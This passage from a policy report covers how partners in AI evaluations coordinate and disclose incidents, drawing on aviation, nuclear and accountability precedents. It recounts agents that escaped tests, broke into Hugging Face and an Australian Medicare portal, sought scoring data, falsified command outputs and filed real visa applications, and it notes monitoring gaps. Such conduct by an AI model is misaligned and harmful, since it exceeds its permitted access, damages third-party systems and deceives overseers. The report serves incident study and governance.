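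The site opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. Only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

### The repair and its causes

For the first weeks after the launch, CMS and its contractors worked from separate command centres, including one in Virginia and one in Maryland. Each contractor could monitor only its own systems, although the systems depended on one another. A member of the rescue team recalled that they often learned from CNN whether the site was working.

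On 22 October the health department appointed an experienced manager to lead the repair. CMS hired QSSI as systems integrator and began to bring the work together at QSSI's centre in Maryland. Managers assigned tasks by skill, regardless of employer, in what CMS called a "badgeless" culture. The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% of the time by the end of the month.

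Many other things changed in the same few weeks:

- Engineers from leading technology companies joined the repair.
- CMS bought new monitoring tools, and a contractor added computing capacity.
- CMS released a temporary tool for viewing plans without an account, which took some of the load off the account system.
- CMS delayed the website for small businesses by another year.
- A 16-day government shutdown ended. It had begun on launch day and cut some key offices to about a third of their staff.

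The load may also have been lighter. By December the site could handle a little over 35,000 people at once, far fewer than had arrived on the first day, and CMS could hold extra visitors in an online waiting room. Accenture didn't replace CGI Federal as main contractor until the following January, so that change can't explain the improvement in November.

CMS's efforts before the launch help narrow down the causes. In August 2013 it raised the number of its technical staff on the project from 51 to 111. It also cut features, and in the last week before the launch it had a contractor more than double the computing capacity. The site still failed, so these measures were not enough without better coordination, at least when they came so late. The engineers who arrived in October may also have been more skilled than the staff who arrived in August.

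According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, everyone agreed that the integrator improved coordination and helped leaders find faults faster. This is decent evidence, although many of the people interviewed had worked on the repair and were likely to think well of it. They also described a group with several layers of managers and advisers, which should have made decisions harder. The repair is therefore better evidence for appointing an integrator than for having a single boss.

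Costs rose even after coordination improved. According to GAO, Accenture's contract grew from $91 million to more than $175 million by June 2014, when important parts of the system were still missing. Some of the increase paid for new requirements.

CMS could give its contractors instructions and replace them. A developer has similar power over an evaluator it pays, but not over a government institute or over METR, which takes no fees. HealthCare.gov failed in public within hours, so CMS knew that it had a coordination problem, whereas the people running an AI programme might never find out that all its partners had left out the same test.

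The most important difference is that the website partners' work had to fit into one product, while a set of AI evaluations needs some disagreement. Evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same hazards, so an integrator for AI tests should coordinate access, timing, scope and test environments but let each evaluator choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions.

### Incident command

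When an AI agent escapes from a test, no one has time to call a meeting of all the partners. Fire services in California faced a similar problem in 1970, when crews from different agencies fought a series of large wildfires with incompatible radios and different names for the same things. They later developed the incident command system, which American emergency services now use for many kinds of crisis.

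One commander sets the objectives. Everyone who arrives joins a section for operations, planning, logistics or finance, whoever employs them. Job titles and procedures are standard, so a crew from another county can start work quickly. If several agencies have legal authority over the incident, their commanders agree on one set of objectives. The command ends with the emergency, and the staff return to their own organisations.

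Donald Moynihan (2009), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, examined how the system worked in several American crises. He treats it as a highly centralised way to run a network, but found that the responders still behaved like a network. Having many members made coordination difficult. Agencies shared authority and sometimes fought over it, and formal command worked better where people trusted one another. A commander who meets another agency's staff for the first time during a disaster can't count on them to follow orders. The fire service in the German city had an advantage because it kept up relationships with its partners between emergencies.

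Partners in an AI test could agree on a commander before the test starts. UK AISI's quick response in July suggests that the organisation running the test environment is the natural first choice. The partners should also agree who can shut down the model elsewhere and who will warn the owners of any system it has entered.

This arrangement would be harder to use in an incident involving several developers. Four developers had similar trouble in tests with Irregular, and none had authority over the others or over the organisations that their models entered. A government body would be better placed to take command across companies, but it would need legal authority and regular exercises with them. Without practice, the partners would have a formal structure but little of the trust that Moynihan found important.

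### Joint tests by government institutes

The ten members of the international network of government AI institutes formally share its governance, which is more members than Provan and Kenis think shared governance can easily handle. For joint tests, however, the network lets one member lead. In early 2025, Singapore's institute led a test of whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages.

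*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the participants' account of the exercise, lists nine of the ten members as taking part, all except the United States. They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, so they needed no developer's consent. They translated more than 6,000 prompts for a test in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers.

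The safeguards held better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The AI judge and the human reviewers sometimes disagreed. Some of the variation probably came from the models, which learn from far more text in English than in Telugu. But the participants also found problems in their own methods, and called for translations that suit the local culture, more thorough testing of the AI judge's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

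Unclear guidelines alone can make partners report different results. Suppose a model behaves identically in two languages, refusing 80% of harmful requests outright, giving vague and partial answers to 10%, and complying with the rest. If the team testing one language counts partial answers as safe and the team testing the other doesn't, the first will report that the safeguards held 90% of the time and the second will report 80%. Bilingual staff from each team could mark a sample of the other's answers to find out how much of a gap comes from the reviewers.

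The network's third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on how well the models did. Developing test methods suits a loose network because nobody has to decide quickly whether to release a model, and a member that disagrees can stay out.

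The British and American institutes have worked together more closely. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the developers released them. They shared the work, but each used its own tests. To test hacking, for example, the American institute used 40 public challenges, while the British one used 47, 32 of them private. Readers therefore can't compare the two scores directly, but the private challenges gave the institutes a chance to notice if the public ones had leaked into a model's training data.

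Shared governance is easy to manage with only two institutes and one developer. The institutes' goals were also closer to each other's than to the developer's, so they could present their requests together. Neither institute could lead the other, and the developer controlled access for both.

### Contractors for the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models, has chosen a structure closer to HealthCare.gov's. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Five cover kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth is for software to run evaluations of AI agents.

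The AI Office is the lead organisation here. It has an advantage over the voluntary programmes because its contractors answer to a body that has powers over developers and is not itself under test. The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do so.

The risk is that nobody will have the job of fitting the six lots together. An agent that manipulates an employee into revealing a password, then uses it to copy itself to another computer, combines manipulation, hacking and loss of control. Three contractors could each leave part of that attack to another. Shared software would help them run tests the same way, but somebody still has to look for hazards that fall between the lots. If the AI Office intends to do this itself, as CMS did, it should name the person responsible and tell the contractors who it is.

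### Which form suits which task

The international network now develops common methods under shared governance, with one member leading each project. This arrangement suits the work because slow decisions do little harm and institutes are more likely to use a method they helped write. The network could improve it by choosing each leader for expertise in the subject and by inviting a member with a different approach to criticise the design.

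Partners running a single test before release need a lead evaluator. The developer can provide the model, accounts and technical support, but a different organisation should lead. It should keep the list of hazards, ask each evaluator what it plans to leave out, and publish what nobody tested. This might take one person a few days. An evaluator with as little time as SecureBio had would benefit if the lead settled access and scope before testing began.

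Repeatedly testing many developers' models calls for a coordinating body. It could hold standing agreements, distribute pooled money, assign evaluators by lottery and keep records of test environments, so that every other customer learns of a fault found in one company's test. Evaluators would still compete for work and access, so they might not trust another evaluator to coordinate them.

No existing organisation fits the role well. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. UK AISI has the money and technical staff, but it tests models itself, so as lead organisation it would have an interest in which tests it kept. The American centre has a much smaller budget and may lose senior officials to the White House. A new body would need secure funding, a board without a developer majority, and time to earn the trust that Provan and Kenis think it needs.

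If the new body had to approve every test, it could slow the programme more than it helped. It could instead set terms once and let evaluators and developers proceed without further approval, while keeping the power to stop a test if it learned of a fault in the environment.

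## How partners learn from each other's incidents

A coordinating body can stop a faulty test only if someone tells it about the fault. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could do the same, but the company didn't pass the warning on to its other customers. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, the operators of another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island, made the same mistake.

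### From detection to correction

Other organisations benefit from an incident only if someone detects it, the organisation responsible decides to disclose it, the notice reaches the people affected, investigators find the causes, and the other organisations fix the same fault in their own systems. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

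An organisation can fail to detect an incident even when someone has seen the warning signs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from it, coordinated on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what that message board meant. They closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents found new gaps within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company concedes some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

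A company that decides to tell bears most of the cost, while other companies get most of the benefit. It may face lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. It also looks more dangerous than a rival that has had just as many incidents and disclosed none. Let *D* be the cost of telling now, *E* the cost if outsiders expose the incident later, and *x* the chance that they do. A company that considers only its own interests will tell if:

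*x* × *E* > *D*

If exposure would harm a company three times as much as disclosing an incident itself, the company will stay silent whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance is usually low, because most test logs are private. It was higher when OpenAI's agents wrote on a public website. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on a Friday in September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for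 weeks.

Investigators also need records, which may be split among the developer, its contractor and the owner of a breached system. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns that the fullest account may lie in logs that nobody monitors or routinely keeps. A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to withhold its analysis from the other parties.

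Organisations that hear about an incident may still fix the wrong problem. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cited by ComplexDiscovery, warns that readers who treat OpenAI's unknown software flaw and Anthropic's open connection as the same failure could choose the wrong remedy.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

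The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead, with money from the FAA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of a cabin crew sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
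2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter for more detail.
3. They remove the name and anything else that could identify the reporter.
4. If the hazard needs attention, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can correct it.
5. They add selected anonymous reports to a public database.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

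NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people trust its reporting system, but not a measure of how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. If reports of one hazard double, the hazard may have become more common, or pilots may have become more willing to report it.

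Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. Its members include the FAA, NASA, airlines, aircraft makers and unions. They traced the chain of events in past accidents, estimated how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and agreed to adopt the best ones voluntarily. Later they added data from routine flights, which let them look for hazards before they caused a crash.

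The FAA reports that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so the team's share is unknown. *Airline safety* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) found that the risk to air passengers worldwide has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If the American risk would also have halved anyway, something else removed about two-thirds of the remaining risk. The team's work is a plausible explanation, but fatal crashes were so rare that a few more or fewer would have changed the figure considerably.

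Partners can have many incident reports and still not correct the problem. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times in a little over three years of earlier data. The FAA could have found this pattern before the collision.

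### Private ratings in nuclear power

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO collects reports of trouble at each plant, picks out the important ones and sends the lessons to all the other plants, something Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do. It also sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other utilities, who can recognise a badly run control room from their own experience.

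INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and doesn't make the ratings public. It shares them with the chief executives of the member companies at a yearly meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs a company money as well as embarrassing it.

Joseph Rees studied how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drawing largely on interviews and industry documents. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement, but he also shows how long peer pressure could take to work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987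 after learning that operators had slept on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner to replace its senior managers. Rees argues that utilities heeded INPO's private criticism partly because a regulator had the power to close their plants.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s, according to industry figures. Over roughly the same period, reactors went from producing under 60% of their potential output to about 90%. Both trends are well measured. INPO probably contributed to them, but nobody has measured how much. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked changes in ownership and market rules to a 10% increase in operating performance.

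INPO's members also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator had circulated warnings about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s.

As with the utilities, a disaster caused by one AI developer could bring strict rules for all of them. But in INPO's early years most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI compete directly, which gives them less reason to share what they learn.

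### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, began to contain it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a post on 21 July that its models were responsible and called its findings preliminary.

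Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests on 23 July. It stopped all such tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It knew what to look for and had kept transcripts that it could search without anyone's permission. OpenAI published its full technical report five weeks after its first disclosure. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing until then, Anthropic might have started its search five weeks later.

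OpenAI then described another test, involving Irregular, on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case around the same time. Google did not confirm its May intrusions until 18 September. Only Anthropic directly attributes its search to OpenAI's disclosure. The link is less certain for Meta and Google, which shared Irregular as a contractor with Anthropic and could have learned of the problem from it.

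The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Software at PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code, had removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published there, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic. If somebody had detected Anthropic's January intrusion at the time and told Irregular's other customers, those customers could have checked their tests before the incidents of April and May.

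Outside evaluators can also find problems that matter to many users of the same software. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, used benchmark software from UK AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model downloaded the answers from GitHub, which the test allowed access to for maintenance. Frontier's public report gave others using the software a reason to check whether their own models could do the same.

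If a company draws too narrow a lesson from an incident, even the next team in the same company may not learn from it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model practising on a copy of a government form had gone to the real State Department website when the copy failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic's July search covered only hacking tests, so it would have missed the May applications. The August applications came after Anthropic had already learned that its models could mistake real systems for simulated ones.

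### The notice to Medicare

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get restricted data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI informed the government far more slowly than it had informed Hugging Face:

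| Incident | Company knew of its role | Company told the system's owner | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | 24 July | 27 July | 3 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | By 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails and text messages the government released in November. OpenAI had found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs, so its staff may have had many cases to sort through. But the company had another opportunity to raise the breach on 1 September, when Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention it, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

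OpenAI finally emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. This was a poor way for a company to report that its own agent had already broken into a government system. Researchers normally use such addresses to report website flaws, and staff could not tell from the address that the message was urgent.

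Staff opened the email about 36 hours later during a daily inbox check. They began verifying the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. They reported the incident to the government's cyber security centre the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

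News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to find and record the breach and another 29 to send the email, and the government took the last nine. Faster notice would have helped, but faster detection could have saved more time. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either, and the government's investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay also put evidence at risk, because an owner that deleted its server logs after 60 days would have lost the record of the break-in before the notice came.

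OpenAI has since shown it can detect some incidents much faster. On 20 September its monitoring flagged a model that had contacted an outside chatbot during training. The alert came within about 15 minutes, and a researcher began checking three minutes later, according to Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, which cites TechCrunch. Staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours. Live monitoring can therefore remove most of the first delay, but someone still has to decide to tell an affected system's owner and know whom to call.

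### Six days with the Hugging Face records

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the investigators' access and its limits in unusual detail.

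The investigators planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because their records proved incomplete. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample could easily make the agents look more single-minded than they were. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a two-day investigation would have produced a noticeably worse account.

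They also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. To check whether they had enough transcripts, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although most transcripts had small gaps.

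Nobody could have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days. If they averaged a million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 32 years of full-time work, and many were longer than a million tokens. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

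GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt they would have detected any. Around 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed a more careful one.

Mother Jones concluded that the outside investigation was "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators largely agree. The choice of questions limited what other developers could learn at least as much as the short time did. OpenAI excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later break-in to its own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its plans to fix them. Other developers would especially want to know how the behaviour arose in training and why monitoring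 missed it. OpenAI addressed both subjects in its own report, but the outside investigators did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the investigators' account, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

OpenAI's July post said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but the investigators found that they seemed mainly to be looking for information about the scoring system, because many had already found that their tasks were impossible. A company that relied on the July post might have hidden its answer keys better but continued to set impossible tasks.

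### What an AI reporting system would need

Existing laws miss many incidents that developers could learn from. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The Next Web points out that the deadlines in the EU's code of practice cover security breaches and serious harm, and that thousands of agent posts on an abandoned wiki fit neither category well. Aviation's confidential system collects mostly events in which nobody was hurt. If one AI incident in 100 causes serious harm, a law that covers only serious harm misses the other 99 that developers could learn from.

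The American government began to design a broader system for reporting incidents in October. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to federal officials, as Hoefer recounts. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. A federal office could alert other agencies quickly, but a company might hesitate to report a minor error to a government that could punish it, and foreign evaluators might hesitate too.

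OpenAI has a voluntary framework that lets any employee flag a possible case of misalignment. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. A full analysis of such a case takes time, but the people whose systems an agent has entered need to be told before it is finished. The framework would work better with a separate deadline for telling them, which could be as short as a day.

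A reporting system for AI needs at least two channels. Owners of affected systems should get an immediate notice with whatever the developer knows, sent to a named person who can act on it. Other developers and evaluators can wait a little longer for a report on the causes, and a neutral body could collect those reports in confidence, as NASA does from pilots. Companies should not be able to use confidentiality to delay warning a victim, just as NASA's protection for pilots doesn't extend to accidents.

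Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Hundreds of thousands of people could have written an anonymous report about a confusing approach to an airport. If only five companies have models capable of a certain attack, a reader has a one in five chance of guessing the company before considering any details. The neutral body would have to promise not to pass reports to enforcement staff, and developers would need a legal reason to believe the promise. INPO's private meetings may be a better model for such a small group, provided independent evaluators can attend and a regulator can act if a company ignores the others.

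In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) observed that researchers often keep flaws to themselves or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They proposed legal protection for researchers acting in good faith and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standard flaw reports to everyone affected. Such a centre could have told all of Irregular's customers about the open connection at once, but only if one of the companies had found and reported it.

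The proposal covers independent researchers, but incidents can also start outside the large developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that includes open models and the many small companies that build agents. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which a worm powered by AI models that anyone can download adapted as it spread between devices. A system open only to the four or five largest companies would be easier to run, but it would receive no reports of such a case.

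Investigators will also need records that agents can't alter. OpenAI has proposed storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can change them, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Contracts could require evaluators to keep their network logs for a year and give them to an investigator on request. For serious incidents, somebody other than the developer should choose which questions to investigate. Britain's planned unit for investigating rogue agents could take on this role if it gets the power to demand records.

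*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October incident in which agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, while looking for answers that didn't exist. Both organisations published reports on the same day, though no law required it. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave, and Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. Neely acknowledges that two willing organisations are a thin basis for a general rule, but readers could compare Trajectory's account with Epoch's.

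Partners could start with faults in test environments, because a report of an open connection reveals little about how a developer trains its models. When the coordinating body warns other customers of a fault, it could ask each to report what it has checked by a fixed date. It could also send a harmless practice notice every few months and time the replies. An address like the one OpenAI used in Australia would fail that drill, and the partners could replace it before a real incident.

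## Who answers for a failure that many contributed to

Partners can fix a fault without settling who should have prevented it. Anthropic and Irregular both changed their procedures after models reached the open internet, but neither has said publicly whose job it was to check the connection. *The Problem of Many Hands*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2004), describes this difficulty in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Separate companies lack even a government's chain of command, so they have no common superior who could question everyone involved.

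### Blaming the top, everyone or no one

People usually blame the person at the top. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, objects that political leaders who "take responsibility" seldom suffer much for it, and that this often ends the search for others who were responsible. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good example. Dobbe recounts how the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly with the help of an automated system that scored people for risk. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election, and he went on to lead the next government.

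Another response is to hold only the organisation responsible. A court then does not have to work out what each employee did, and the organisation has the most money to pay compensation. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to stopping there. If only the organisation is at fault, its members are either all equally to blame or all blameless, whatever each of them did. Employees also still bear many of the costs and have to carry out the reforms.

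The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed almost no one. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks that avoiding blame weakened the commission's advice. Its best-known diagnosis was a "failure of imagination", and when it described poor management, it wrote that "information was not shared" without naming anyone who had failed to share it. A reader who wanted to redesign the offices involved could not tell which ones had failed.

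Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators can trace responsibility to individuals more often than these three responses suggest. He holds a person responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He interprets both conditions strictly, so familiar excuses fail.

People who contribute to a failure can be responsible for it even if someone else would have done the same. Suppose a committee of five unanimously approves the release of a dangerous model, and three votes would have been enough. No member could have changed the result alone, so under a simple test of cause nobody is responsible. Thompson instead asks whether a vote would have been necessary without the two surplus votes. Each of the five votes passes that test, and all five members have something to answer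 for.

Ignorance is no excuse if the person should have known. If a company rewards speed, anyone competent would expect some crew to skip a check, so an executive there can be held responsible even without having foreseen which crew or which check. People who say they had no choice usually mean that all their choices were unpleasant, so an investigator should ask what those choices were.

Responsibility also comes in degrees. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's earlier book, says that people who fought a policy are less responsible than those who pushed it, and that people with more knowledge or resources are more responsible than those with less. Responsibility also follows people from job to job. Abe Beame deserved little blame for the emergency measures he took as mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s, but he deserved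 a good deal for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because he had earlier been the city's budget director and its controller. People in AI move between developers, evaluators and government, so an investigator who looked only at current job titles would miss this kind of responsibility.

Even a thorough investigation may be unable to trace most of the harm to anyone's fault. The damage from the Deepwater Horizon spill was far greater than the sum of the individual mistakes behind it. Thompson proposes that after a failure, investigators should separate personal errors from structural faults, and somebody should then appoint named overseers to monitor and correct the structure. Those overseers will be answerable if it fails again in the same way.

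He admits that this involves even more people. The new ones, however, have a single job and no interest that conflicts with it. Before the spill, one American agency both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, and the government afterwards split it into three. Credit-rating agencies had a financial conflict before the crisis of 2007, because the banks that sold securities also chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave high ratings to securities that were nearly worthless. The US Senate voted for an independent board that would assign an agency to rate each new security, much as the Gujarat trial assigned auditors to plants, but Congress dropped the idea from the final law.

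Overseers need both independence and knowledge, and Thompson concedes that the two conflict. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years among its staff, and they make friends there. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Thompson offers his three cases as sketches, and they are better evidence that vague investigations produce vague reforms than that appointing overseers prevents disasters.

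### Who can demand an explanation

Naming a responsible person achieves little if nobody can question them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum. The actor must explain its conduct and may face consequences. The forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body, questions and judges the actor.

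On this definition, publishing information isn't enough, because readers of even an honest and detailed system card can't make the developer answer questions about it. Asking for advice isn't enough either. The outsiders OpenAI invited to criticise its plans for testing gpt-oss influenced the work, but they couldn't impose consequences for how the company carried it out.

The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman usually can't punish an agency, but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. An outside evaluator such as METR could fill the ombudsman's role well, because it can question a developer's staff and publish a judgement. But for most developers and most findings, there is no equivalent of the parliament to put pressure on the developer.

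Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility for a failure that many people contributed to. It can hold the organisation to account as a body, hold the person at the top responsible, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He finds the last the fairest, though it takes the most work. The first two are nearly useless against a multi-partner programme as a whole, because it usually isn't a legal entity and has no one in charge. Two partners can each show that they did what they had promised, leaving the forum unable to attribute the failure to either of them. Partners can prevent this only by agreeing in advance which of them will answer for the joint result.

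An organisation can also answer to too many forums, each with its own idea of good conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, studied it at ICANN, the organisation that runs the internet's system of domain names. He separates five things that people mean by accountability:

- transparency, or revealing what the organisation did
- liability, or facing consequences for it
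- controllability, or doing what those in charge want
- responsibility, or following the rules
- responsiveness, or meeting the needs of the people it serves

Koppell argues that an organisation becomes less effective when it tries to satisfy all its critics and they hold different ideas of accountability, a problem he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". His example is ICANN, which was only about four years old and had many other difficulties, so this one case can't show how much of its trouble came from conflicting demands. But the description fits an AI evaluator well. Readers want METR to publish its evidence, a developer wants it to respect confidentiality, and governments may want an early warning that the other two don't hear about. METR cannot fully satisfy all three, and it would help if its agreements ranked these duties before a conflict arose.

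### When having to explain improves judgement

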